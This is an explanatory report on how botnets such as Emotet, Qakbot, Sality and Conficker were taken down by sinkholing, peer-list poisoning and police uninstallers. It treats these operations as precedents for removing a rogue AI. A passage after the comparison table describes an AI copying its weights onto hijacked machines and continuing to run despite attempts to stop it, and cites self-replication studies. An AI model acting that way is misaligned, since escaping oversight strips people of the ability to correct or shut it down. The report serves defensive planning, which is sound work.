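# Botnet takedowns and sinkholing as precedents for removing a rogue AI from hijacked computers

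## What is a botnet, and what does shutting one down involve?

A botnet is a network of computers infected with the same malicious software (malware) and controlled together without their owners' consent. Each infected computer is called a bot, as is the malware running on it, and the person or group that controls the network is its operator. Sality, one of the oldest botnets, appeared in 2003 and still had more than 15,000 infected machines in August 2026, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical work against it. Other botnets are far larger. In March 2026 the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported American, Canadian and German action against four botnets that together held more than three million routers, web cameras and similar devices. Owners are "typically unaware of the infection", according to *Qakbot Malware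 Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the US Justice Department's announcement about a botnet of some 700,000 computers.

A takedown is a coordinated action to end an operator's control of a botnet, whether or not anyone cleans the infected machines. Police forces, prosecutors and security companies have carried out such operations for more than a decade. The takedowns of Emotet (2021), Qakbot (2023), the 911 S5 proxy network (2024) and Sality (2026) used different enough methods to show what a takedown can and cannot achieve.

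### One computer, from infection to use

Suppose the malware Emotet is sent to a home computer running Windows. The owner receives an email that looks like an invoice, a shipping notice or information about COVID-19, with a Word document attached or linked. It helps that the email often seems to come from someone in the owner's contact list, as the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* notes. When opened, the document may show a prompt to "enable macros", which are small programs stored inside a document. If the owner agrees, hidden code installs Emotet. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a statement from the European Union's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, describes this process as fully automated on the criminals' side.

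Other botnets spread in other ways. 911 S5's operators hid their software in free VPN applications, which route a user's traffic through another server, usually for privacy. Victims downloaded these along with pirated games, according to the FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service*. Sality attached itself to ordinary program files and travelled with them through shared folders and removable drives, so new infections kept appearing without the operator doing anything.

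Once installed, the malware has to survive a restart, because a program that exists only in the computer's memory is lost when the power goes off. Windows keeps a list of programs to launch when a user logs in, and much malware adds itself to that list. Qakbot deleted its entry while it was running and restored it before the machine restarted, according to CISA and FBI's *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), a US government advisory. Someone inspecting the list on a running machine would therefore not have found Qakbot's entry, and restarting the machine did not remove the malware.

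The bot then needs instructions. Most home computers sit behind a router or firewall that blocks incoming connections, so the operator usually cannot contact them directly. Instead, for as long as the infection lasts, the bot connects at intervals to a command server, which supplies instructions and updates. Much of what defenders can do depends on this arrangement, because whoever answers in the operator's place can communicate with machines that outsiders usually could not reach otherwise.

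How the operator uses the computer depends on market demand. Emotet and Qakbot both served mainly as loaders, malware that installs other malware, often for paying customers. Emotet's operators sold access to other criminal groups, and Eurojust and Europol name the malware operations TrickBot and Ryuk among the beneficiaries. Qakbot gave several ransomware groups their initial access to victims' networks. These groups lock a victim's files or systems and demand payment to restore them. A computer that started with one infection could end up with several, each belonging to a different group, which complicates cleanup.

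Botnets can also steal money directly. For about eight years, Sality's main product was EggJagger, a program that watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses. When a victim copied an address to make a payment, EggJagger replaced it with one that belonged to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least about $150,000, a modest sum for a botnet that ran for two decades, though other programs earned more. The operator also occasionally used the infected machines to attack websites. On 25 February 2022, a day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality's bots flooded a Ukrainian web forum with traffic while its users were discussing the fighting around Kharkiv. In this kind of attack, called a distributed denial-of-service attack, so many computers request pages at once that the site stops responding to anyone.

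911 S5 sold the use of home internet connections through residential proxies. A residential proxy is a home computer or device that relays someone else's internet traffic, so that the traffic appears to come from that home. Banks and government offices tend to trust a household connection more than an unknown server abroad. According to the Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, the United States traced an estimated 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to IP addresses in this network. The owner of such a computer might notice nothing until an investigator asked about a crime committed through their connection.

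### How orders reach the bots

The simplest design has every bot report to a central server. This lets the operator easily see how many bots there are and where, but it has what *XG-BoT* (2022), a paper on detecting botnets, calls a single point of failure. Without the server, the bots get no orders. Defenders can also use the server to find victims. Access to Qakbot's infrastructure let the FBI identify more than 700,000 infected computers. The difficulties for defenders are mostly legal and geographic, since they must find the server and then get somebody to hand it over. Qakbot's operators had long rented from hosting companies that ignored complaints and did not cooperate with police. A central design can also use many machines. 911 S5 ran on about 150 servers around the world, roughly half of them leased from American companies, and Emotet ran on several hundred with different functions.

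Operators can hide the server that controls a botnet behind layers of relays. Qakbot had three tiers. Its administrators promoted some infected computers to "supernodes" by having them download an extra module. Ordinary bots communicated only with these supernodes, which relayed the traffic through a second tier of servers to the control server. CISA and the FBI counted 853 active supernodes in 63 countries in June 2023, and the set changed frequently. These layers make tracing hard because a defender who follows the traffic from one victim's computer arrives at another victim's computer.

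Bots often find their server by a domain name, the kind of readable address that a web browser uses, and a court or a registry can take that name away. Some malware gets around this with a domain generation algorithm, which computes new domain names at which to look for the operator. If the old name stops working, the bot tries the new ones until a server responds. Defenders must register or block every name, because the operator needs only one. For one version of the Conficker worm, that meant 50,000 names a day, according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders. But every bot contains the algorithm, so anyone who works out how it operates can also compute the coming names. Researchers did this to a botnet called Torpig and controlled it for ten days, according to *A Survey of Advances in Botnet Technologies* (2017).

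In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. Each bot keeps a peer list of other bots' addresses. The operator sends an order to a few machines, which pass it on until it reaches the whole network. Most home computers cannot accept connections from outside, so traffic for the rest passes through the minority that can; in Sality these were the "super peers". Peer-to-peer designs make seizure hard because there is no single server whose loss would stop the instructions. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, adds that the usual kind of redirection fails for the same reason, since it needs a server to redirect bots away from.

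Operators mix these designs, so a botnet that looks immune to seizure may still depend on something a court can order seized. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes hybrids in which some bots listen for connections as servers while the others act only as clients, with encryption between them. Qakbot similarly used victims' computers as relays in front of a central server. Sality's bots passed lists of web addresses to each other over a peer-to-peer network, but the malware at those addresses sat on ordinary web servers. Police in four countries therefore had domains to act against in 2026, while CrowdStrike dealt with the peer-to-peer network.

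### What a takedown may aim at

News reports tend to call a botnet "dismantled" whether the operation ended the operator's control, cleaned the infected machines or stopped the operator. An operation may do one of these without the others.

Defenders end the operator's control by seizing the command servers or by sinkholing, which means redirecting the bots' traffic from the operator's servers or peers to machines the defenders run. This stops new orders from reaching the bots but doesn't remove the malware. After the Sality operation, CrowdStrike warned that malware already on the infected machines "remains active and should be removed". For example, a copy of EggJagger installed the week before the operation would presumably have kept replacing addresses in the clipboard without further instructions.

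Cleaning the infected computers is a separate and larger job, because it has to be done on every machine. In remote uninstallation, defenders send infected computers a file or command that removes or disables the malware. Police did this with Emotet and Qakbot, but in both cases they removed only the botnet's own software and left any ransomware or password stealer it had already delivered. Defenders can also notify owners and rely on them to remove the malware, which they may not do. After the 911 S5 operation, the FBI published instructions for finding and removing the VPN applications. HKCERT's *Massive "911 S5" Botnet Affecting Nearly 19 Million IP Addresses Worldwide*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, warned that infected devices remained a risk until their owners acted. For Sality, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to identify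 infected machines and notify the victims, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

Stopping the operator usually means arresting them, though seizing their money may also hurt them. An operator who keeps the skills, source code and customers can start again with new servers. In the 911 S5 case, police arrested the alleged administrator, YunHe Wang. In the Emotet case, Ukrainian police identified two participants and filmed a raid on a home, according to *Europol* (2021), a report from OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. The Qakbot announcement mentions $8.6 million in seized cryptocurrency and no arrests. Sality's operator remains unidentified and at large, and Martin notes that it is unclear whether the disruption will prevent the botnet from being rebuilt.

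All four operations went after the operator's control. None attempted a full clean-up of the infected machines.

| Botnet | Date of operation | Ending the operator's control | Cleaning the infected machines | Stopping the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | Yes | Emotet only | In part: two suspects identified |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Yes | Qakbot only | Money seized, no arrest announced |
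| 911 S5 | May 2024 | Yes | Left to owners | Yes: one arrest |
| Sality | August 2026 | Yes | Left to owners | No arrest announced |

Like a botnet, an AI that copied itself to other people's machines would be unwanted software on many computers, but it could decide for itself what to do next. It would be a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside anyone's control and keeps running despite attempts to stop it. To spread, it would have to copy its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model. Each new machine, or host, would then have to run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference and, for large models, requires specialised chips with a lot of memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI agent as self-replicating when it sets up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In *Language Models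 Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) got language models to do this on vulnerable machines, and the copies could repeat the process. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) write that small models may be months away from doing it on cheap household devices, where there would be no central point to shut off. Critics doubt this. One, a software executive quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, objects that the target machines in Anthropic's test required no login and that the researchers had told the programs to spread. A Sality bot cut off from its operator can't take on new tasks, but a rogue AI might have no operator, and a copy cut off from all the others could still work out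 a next step on its own host. Applying botnet methods to a rogue AI therefore requires knowing which of them work only because bots need orders.

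## How does sinkholing cut infected machines off from their operator?

A bot may find its operator using the numeric address of a command server, a domain name, a routine that computes domain names, or a list of other infected machines. Sinkholing changes what the bot finds when it uses one of these. How hard that is depends mostly on how many places the bot can look and how many people control them.

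### Seized names and addresses

Suppose a bot's command server has a domain name ending in .com. To connect, the bot first looks up the server's numeric IP address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. The result depends on records kept by the registry, which manages all names with a given ending, and by the registrar, the company that sold the operator the name. If either one changes the record, voluntarily or under a court order, the next lookup returns the address of a machine that the defenders run. The bots then connect to that machine instead of the operator's server, even if the server is still working.

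Somebody then has to keep the domain name registered, since the operator could buy it back if it expired. Shadowserver (2025) describes a sister organisation, the Registrar of Last Resort, which exists to hold malicious names in quarantine.

If the malware contains a numeric address, there is no directory entry to change, so defenders have to ask the company that rents out the server to hand it over or disconnect it. Internet providers can also block or redirect traffic to that address, but only for their own customers. Fixed addresses make bots easy to cut off. Researchers had already used them to do so before 2009, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account by a security technologist at ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Success depends largely on which hosting company the operator has chosen. Spamhaus (2026) tracks the registrars and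 hosting networks behind command servers and identifies those that struggle to control the number of botnet operators among their customers.

If defenders only disconnect a botnet's server, the bots keep trying to reach it, and nobody learns where they are. A sinkhole receives those attempts, so it keeps the operator out and also gives the defenders a list of infected addresses.

These methods can work on a large scale. In November 2026, police seized 235 servers and 257 domains in one round of Operation Endgame, a continuing international campaign against the suppliers of criminal software, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. The 2016 action against Avalanche, an infrastructure shared by many malware families, involved far more domains. Defenders sinkholed more than 800,000 of them and police arrested five suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybercrime network Avalanche brought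 down by global operation*. A prosecutor quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice said that 40 countries cooperated.

### Conficker and the race to register names

Defenders first countered domain generation algorithms by computing the upcoming domain names and registering them before the operator did. *Conficker Working Group* (The Rendon Group, 2011) describes an attempt in late 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. After authorities took down Srizbi's command servers at a hosting facility called McColo, the security company FireEye registered the names that the bots would try next. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer pay for the registrations and the operators regained control. The study was written for the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with fifteen people who fought Conficker, the next botnet of this kind.

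Conficker was a worm, malware that spreads across networks without anyone opening a file. It appeared in November 2008 and infected the many Windows machines whose owners had not installed a security fix Microsoft had released a few weeks earlier. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried them every three hours. Researchers easily extracted the algorithm that generated the names and used it to predict the lists for future dates. They couldn't use the names to give the bots orders, because Conficker accepted only files carrying its author's digital signature, but they could stop the author from registering them.

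At first a few researchers bought the names themselves. One small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day at its own expense, presumably because the first two versions of the worm each had a list of 250. At commercial prices this cost thousands of dollars a day, with no end in sight (CircleID, 2009). In February 2009 ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the registries behind .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz began blocking the names directly. The Chinese authorities did the same for .cn, more readily than the researchers had expected. By 12 February the coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, held every name the worm would produce for the next ten days.

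Some of the random-looking names already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that the bots were due to contact on 13 March, and millions of simultaneous connections could have slowed its website or taken it offline. The airline pointed the name at one of the group's sinkholes in time. Somebody had to check each name that was already registered by hand, and registries shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and had to restore them.

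Conficker's author followed this closely. In late February a new version appeared with a much larger pool of domain names. Most of the researchers called it Conficker C.

| Version | First seen | Names per day | Domain endings | Could update from other bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 | No |
| Conficker B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 | No |
| Conficker C | February 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | 110 or 116, depending on the count | Yes |

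Most of the added domain endings belonged to individual countries, so the group had to persuade more than a hundred national registries to cooperate, and it had less than three weeks to do so. ICANN had never tried to contact them all in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, and one registry accused it of making threats. Others wanted a court order before they would block any domains. Piscitello observes that when the list changes every day, even one day spent on a court order can delay the response.

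Even a few refusals could leave most of the bots within the operator's reach. Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, or 1 percent, so an operator who registered a single name would have reached about one bot in a hundred that day. Under the older versions, one name reached every bot that was online, so the new design made the bots harder for the operator to reach too. But if the names were spread evenly over 110 endings and one registry refused to help, about 450 names would have stayed open. An operator who registered all of them would have reached nearly 99 percent of the bots in a day, even though the defenders had blocked more than 99 percent of the names.

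The author may never have tried this. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two names because of human error, and more machines running the older versions upgraded themselves to Conficker C. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. The press expected a catastrophe on 1 April, when the larger pool came into use, but the group had blocked the names and nothing happened. A week later the author sent Conficker C machines an update through the worm's new peer-to-peer channel, which needed no domain names. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software that pressed victims to pay.

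Piscitello concludes that blocking domain names "does not scale", because a worm's author can add names and top-level domains faster than defenders can enlist registries. That seems right as a forecast, but the Conficker effort still achieved a good deal. A year after the outbreak, most of the botnet was running older versions of the worm, which had no peer-to-peer channel as a backup. The Rendon Group found no sign that the author had sent these versions anything after the two slips in March, although most owners of the infected machines had still not removed the worm.

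### Poisoning a peer list: GameOver Zeus

In a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders have to join the network and change the bots' peer lists. They do this by spreading false information through the exchanges bots use to keep track of one another. Police used a different method against Emotet, sending its bots an update with new server addresses.

In 2014 defenders sinkholed GameOver Zeus, a botnet that combined a peer-to-peer network with a domain generation algorithm. If they had only cut the bots off from their peers, the operator could have reached the bots again through the generated domain names. CrowdStrike, which took part, says the work on the domain names and the work on the peer network had to happen together. Researchers reverse-engineered the algorithm and drew up two large lists of names to sinkhole, one for Russia's .ru domain and one for all other endings. They also released their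 own peer list into the network, which spread from bot to bot, kept the operator from introducing new peers, and led the infected machines to the sinkhole.

The third part of the takedown was to disrupt the operator's back-end servers. A false peer list takes time to spread, and in the first few hours the operator can still reach many bots and could use them to undo the changes. Disrupting the servers gave the false list time to spread through the network.

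### Sality, 31 August 2026

The operation against Sality used the same kind of technique on a much older network. Tillmann Werner, a researcher at CrowdStrike, called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever done, according to Martin. It involved two takeovers because Sality was two separate peer-to-peer networks that had the same operator but used incompatible protocols and different cryptographic keys.

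On an infected computer behind a firewall, Sality kept a limited list of super peers, the network's relays, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. The bot raised a peer's reputation when it responded, lowered it when it didn't, and eventually deleted peers that stayed silent. This kept the list current as owners cleaned their machines or switched them off. But Sality didn't require a password or key, so any publicly reachable machine that completed the opening exchange correctly counted as a peer, including a security company's server.

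CrowdStrike used these routine checks to make bots discard the entries for genuine super peers, then filled the empty places with its own sinkholes. It started with the super peers because isolating them stopped the operator's messages from spreading. Most of the other infected machines, like the one in the office, sat behind firewalls or home routers, so the company had to wait for them to make contact. When such a machine reached a sinkhole during a routine check, the sinkhole cleared the remaining genuine peers from the machine's list. The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines.

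An operator who noticed this would normally send out a corrected version of the malware. Sality's operator could not easily do so, because Sality was embedded in other program files and had no way to replace itself. A new strain would have competed with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet. The bots were therefore still running essentially the same protocol as twenty years earlier, with the same weaknesses.

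Sality checked each program it received against a public key stored in the malware, and only the holder of the matching private key could produce a program that passed. So the defenders could change which machines a bot communicated with, but could not use the same channel to send it a removal tool. This largely explains why the operation isolated the infected machines and left the owners to clean them.

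#### Why the domains had to go at the same time

Sality's operator could send programs directly through the network or deliver them using lists of web addresses. The last lists before the takedown held seven addresses for one network and two for the other. Several looked like links to images or PDF files, and some of the sites had Hungarian or Romanian domain endings. The sites were hosted partly on the operator's own web servers and partly on other people's.

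A bot with no genuine peers left would still have had the last list of addresses it received. If the operator had put a new file at one of those addresses, the bot could have downloaded it and returned to the operator's control. If police had seized the addresses first, the operator could have sent out a new list through the still-working peer-to-peer network. The authorities therefore had to take down the addresses and the peer-to-peer network at the same time. In the same operation, American agencies seized domains in the United States and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe, according to the Justice Department.

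According to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), Europol had helped police in different countries find and take down parts of Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly planning calls in the final weeks before the operation. The earlier seizures had not stopped the botnet.

#### An operator still at large

Police arrested nobody, though CrowdStrike places the group behind Sality in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, according to Martin.

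The history of Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, suggests that an operator who remains free can replace a botnet after losing it. Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over one version in September 2011. By March 2012 researchers were sinkholing its successor, Kelihos.B, which had 118,000 infected systems. Sophos (2012) recorded that the operators abandoned Kelihos.B within about a week and that a third version, Kelihos.C, followed. In 2017 defenders sinkholed the network again, and this time police also arrested Pyotr Levashov. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as the main person behind Kelihos and two botnets before it.

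CrowdStrike said the Sality operation left the botnet irrecoverable, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). That may well be true of the isolated machines, given how little the operator can change about them. But CrowdStrike was judging its own work, and only three months have passed. The operation also left the operator free to build a new botnet, as the people behind Kelihos did twice.

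### What a sinkhole counts

A sinkhole records the time and source IP address of every connection it receives. The number of addresses is not a reliable measure of the botnet's size, because addresses don't correspond one-to-one with machines.

Many internet providers periodically give a household a new address. Suppose a botnet has 10,000 machines, each of which gets a new address every day, and no address is used twice. The sinkhole would record 10,000 addresses on any one day and 300,000 over a 30-day month, even though the botnet had not grown.

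Counting addresses can also miss infected machines. All the computers in an office usually share one public address, so fifty infected machines there may be counted as one. Figures for Conficker suggest that the undercount can be large. A year after the outbreak, The Rendon Group estimated that the older versions had infected between five and thirteen million computers behind about six million addresses. The two errors partly cancel, but not necessarily exactly, which is probably why the range is so wide.

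Sality shows how widely figures for a botnet's size can differ. Investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to it over its lifetime. At its peak it gave the operator access to perhaps a million machines, and on the day of the takedown it had a little over 15,000 infected machines. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* distinguishes the botnet's historical reach from the number of machines under control at the end. Kapko, by contrast, writes that it infected more than 11 million "devices", which counts every address as a separate machine.

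With some malware, each installation sends its own identifier, which allows a more accurate count. The Kelihos.B figure of 118,000 came from such identifiers, so it should be more reliable than a count of addresses. Without identifiers, a single day's count is usually safer than a monthly total, though it misses any computer that was switched off. For a responder, the trend matters as much as the total. Daily connections may fall because owners are cleaning their machines or because the bots have found another way to reach their operator, and the count alone doesn't show which.

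### From the sinkhole to the owner

The sinkhole's records are also the starting point for the clean-up. Usually only the internet provider can match an address to a customer, and it needs both the address and the time of the connection to do so.

Shadowserver is the go-between for many takedowns. It runs its own sinkholes and also receives data from police and companies. It sorts the infected addresses by network and sends each network's owner a free daily report on that network alone. National computer emergency teams get the reports for their whole country, and NCSC Ireland describes how sinkhole data reaches these teams so that as many victims as possible get help. A provider that receives a report can look up the customer and send a warning, but the customer then has to believe it and remove the malware.

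At the end of 2024, more than 9,000 organisations and 201 national teams received these reports, according to Shadowserver. When data arrives all at once, for example when police seize an operator's database of past infections, Shadowserver sends out a special report. Its *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* explains that networks that sign up late can ask for a backdated copy. It also warns that the malware may have installed other programs, so removing only the reported malware may not be enough.

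Notification coverage varies by region. At the end of 2024, networks that subscribe directly held 63 percent of IPv4 addresses in Europe, but only 33 percent in South America and 29 percent in Asia. The real gap is smaller, because tens of thousands of other network owners get the information through their national team. But Conficker's infections were concentrated in Asia, especially India, and in Brazil. If later botnets have a similar spread, notification is weakest where many of the infected machines are.

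Funding is also a problem. Shadowserver needs at least $5 million a year to operate, but fewer than 1 percent of the organisations that receive its free reports help fund it. The rest of the budget comes from donors and governments, especially the British foreign ministry.

### What keeps running

Sinkholing leaves the malware in place, and even ordinary malware can do harm without new orders. Conficker blocked access to antivirus companies' websites and switched off Windows' automatic updates, and a sinkhole did not turn them back on. This left the owner exposed to other criminals and would have made it harder to download a removal tool. The worm also kept spreading. In May 2009, after defenders had been blocking its domain names for months, the security company Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Sality can presumably still spread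 too. A newly infected machine would probably start with an outdated peer list, and it would end up isolated like the others only if the sinkholes were still running.

Defenders have to keep their sinkholes running for as long as infected machines remain. In May 2018 the FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, malware that infected routers and similar devices. Nearly four years later, Shadowserver was still sending daily reports of infected devices. By then the attackers had moved on to a more advanced replacement, Cyclops Blink, which the old sinkhole did nothing to stop.

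Conficker's defenders began asking in February 2009 how long they would have to keep registering and blocking domain names, and never settled on an answer. Most national registries agreed to block names until the end of that year. Some later refused to keep blocking the names for Conficker C, because blocking them and investigating collisions took staff time that nobody paid for. Members of the Working Group kept registering names months ahead and checked each day's list again just before it came into use. If they stopped, the author could register one of the day's 250 names and reach millions of machines again. Several members also worried that another criminal group or a government might take over the botnet. That would have required getting past the author's signature check, which they thought was difficult but possible for some experts.

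## How did police make Emotet delete itself, and why did it return?

Each Emotet bot carried a list of numeric addresses and didn't use domain names, so seizing domains would not have affected it. The operators also kept changing the servers behind those addresses. Police in eight countries took over the servers that supplied the bots with updates, and used the next update to cut the bots off from the operators. The action, which Dutch prosecutors called Operation LadyBird, took more than two years to prepare. The operators had Emotet running again less than ten months after the takeover.

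### Finding the servers

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking Trojan that recorded victims' network traffic to financial institutions, according to *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023). By the time police were investigating, it was mainly a loader for hire, used to install other criminals' malware.

The German investigation began in 2018 with a mistake by the operators. According to the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram (2022) in *Gefangen im Netz*, they had left log files publicly readable on a server in Brazil that supplied malware linked to Emotet. The logs pointed to a server in Germany, which police put under surveillance. That server yielded no further leads, but investigators found others by analysing the malware itself and monitored the traffic of many of them.

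The Dutch police opened their own case in July 2019, after a warning from the American authorities. Two of the officers later described the investigation to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. The police worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet and published what they found. The specialists signed confidentiality agreements and explained how each new version of the malware worked, while the police shared what they saw in the traffic between servers. By April 2020 they had mapped the network well. Emotet consisted of three botnets, which researchers called epochs. Each had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, so a bot in one could not communicate with the servers of another.

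Emotet's servers were arranged in three tiers, according to an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021). The first tier consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of the hack. These relayed traffic to a second tier, which the operators rented, and the second tier relayed it to a third, which hosted the operators' control panels. Every bot had a list of dozens of first-tier servers. Closing a few would have achieved little, because the bot would have tried the next address.

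While monitoring Emotet, the police could see companies becoming infected. Some time usually passed between an infection and any ransomware attack, so a warning could still help, but it might also alert the operators. The Dutch officers chose to warn victims as quickly as they could, through discreet channels.

In September 2020 the operators moved two of their three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands, which let Dutch police break into them. Dutch law allows this when police are investigating serious crimes, but only on Dutch territory, so until then the officers had only been able to listen in. They entered the servers at night, when the operators were less active, and watched them start new campaigns and collect stolen passwords.

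Investigators also found backups on some of the servers. The operators could have used these to resume business fairly quickly after an ordinary seizure, according to *International police operation LadyBird* (2021), a statement by the Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie). To keep the operators out for longer, police had to change the bots as well as seize the servers.

### An update from the police

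An infected computer tried to contact the first-tier servers on its list about every fifteen minutes. If the operators had released a new version of Emotet, the bot downloaded and installed it. On 26 January 2021, police put their own file in place of the new version, and bots began to download it as they would any other update. The Dutch and German police had already built servers for the bots to connect to.

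The file replaced the malware's list of servers and its encryption keys. From then on the bot contacted only police servers, and an operator who intercepted the traffic would have lacked the key. The police servers passed nothing on. Newman states that they recorded each computer's IP address and routing information so that someone could notify the victim, and collected none of the owner's content.

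Defenders could not send Sality's bots a removal tool in this way, because they lacked the private key that the bots required. The police had taken over the servers that Emotet's bots got their updates from, which presumably gave them whatever a bot needed to accept a file.

The police also had to lock the operators out everywhere at about the same time, because an operator who still controlled a main server could have sent another update and taken the bots back. German police seized 17 servers in Germany. Borncity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), a German technology blog's account of the police announcement, reports that police in Ukraine took control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators. The British National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) puts the worldwide total at 700 servers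 or more.

The police file was slow to reach some machines because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive it. By 19 February, more than three weeks after the takeover, about 2,000 computers in the United States had the file. Newman told the court that thousands more with recent infections did not have it, and asked for another two weeks to distribute it.

### The delayed uninstaller

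The police file also contained an uninstaller prepared by Germany's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA). Hasherezade and Segura (2021), writing for the security company Malwarebytes, analyzed how it worked.

When the file started, it compared the computer's clock with a deadline of 25 April 2021. The code numbers months from zero, so the researcher who first spotted the deadline misread it as 25 March. Before the deadline, the file kept repeating the check while running a nearly ordinary copy of Emotet that reported to the police servers. After the deadline, it went straight to removing Emotet.

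Emotet had two ways to survive a restart. On most computers it added itself to the list of programs that Windows launches at login. If it had administrator rights, it installed itself as a system service, a program that Windows runs in the background. The uninstaller deleted both the list entry and the service. It then tried to move the malware's file into a folder for temporary files, and exited.

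The move failed because of a small programming error. The uninstaller asked Windows for an unused file name in the temporary folder, but it passed a 0 instead of a nonzero number, so Windows also created an empty file with that name. When the uninstaller tried to move the malware there, the name was taken. Hasherezade and Segura considered the error harmless because nothing left on the computer would launch the malware.

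Emotet stopped running and removed the entries that would have restarted it, but its file stayed on the disk. Bertram describes this file as quarantined. On 16 April the BKA had published a detection rule that owners could use to find the file.

The uninstaller removed only Emotet. A security researcher quoted in Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* warned that IcedID, QakBot and TrickBot would survive it. Each could give criminals access to a computer without Emotet. An office that had caught TrickBot through Emotet would therefore still have been exposed to ransomware through TrickBot after Emotet was gone.

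#### Why wait three months?

The police could have set the uninstaller to act at once. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that a BKA spokesperson, asked why the agency had waited, pointed to its January statement. The police wanted to identify the infected systems to secure evidence and to let the owners carry out "a complete system clean-up". Hasherezade and Segura had guessed that the police waited because administrators needed time to check their machines for other infections.

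The delay makes sense because the uninstaller left other malware in place. While a disarmed copy of Emotet checked in every fifteen minutes, the police could tell that a computer at that address was infected, quite possibly with something worse. They lost that signal once the copy stopped running. The police passed the addresses to national computer emergency teams, and three months is not long for getting a warning from those teams to each owner.

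The delay also meant leaving malware running on other people's computers for three months when the police could have stopped it. The danger was small because they had cut the malware off from its operators, but only as long as they kept control of the new servers. There was a separate dispute over whether police may send code to private computers at all, which Hasherezade and Segura called "a thorny topic".

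### What the numbers count

Official figures that appear to give the size of the Emotet botnet differ by a factor of thirty because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.6 million | IP addresses worldwide that appeared to have an infected computer at some time between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021 | Newman |
| Over 45,000 | Those that appeared to be in the United States and still infected | Newman |
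| About 2,000 | Computers in the United States that had received the police file by 19 February 2021 | Newman |
| More than 50,000 | Systems worldwide that police had redirected to their own servers by mid-April 2021 | SearchSecurity, citing the BKA |

The first figure covers almost ten months, during which many owners will have removed Emotet and changing addresses will have inflated the count. The figure of 50,000, about 3 percent of the addresses, is much closer to the number of computers the operation changed.

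The American figures are harder to reconcile. If 45,000 computers in the United States were still infected in late January, it is odd that only 2,000 had fetched an update after three weeks of trying every fifteen minutes. Some were probably switched off, and some may have had trouble reaching a working server. But most of the gap more likely arose because the 45,000 included computers that were already clean, or counted the same computers more than once under different addresses. The Justice Department dropped the words "currently-infected" from its press release and gave the 45,000 only as the American share of the total.

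The German operation can only have reached computers that had received the police file, although SearchSecurity reported that it had uninstalled all remaining Emotet malware worldwide. On any other infected computers, Emotet would have kept running, with a list of servers that no longer led to its operators.

### Back through TrickBot

At about 9:26 pm UTC on Sunday 14 November 2021, researchers in Germany who were monitoring several TrickBot botnets saw bots receive an instruction to download a new file. TrickBot was another loader, and Emotet had often installed it. The researchers' automated system identified the new file as Emotet. Police had taken Emotet down in January, so the researchers doubted the result and checked it by hand.

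The researchers' company, G DATA Advanced Analytics (2021), published the findings the next day. The new program disguised its code in the same style as the old one and packed its messages to the server the same way. Its encryption was different, and it now sent its traffic over HTTPS, the protocol that protects ordinary web browsing. It carried a list of twenty servers. A time stamp in the file showed that somebody had built the program only 35 minutes before the researchers saw it arrive. Cryptolaemus and the security company Advanced Intel independently reported the same thing.

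Emotet's operators began sending infected emails again on 15 November, according to a timeline by Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks. By 7 December, computers infected with Emotet were receiving Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security that criminals also use to move through a victim's network.

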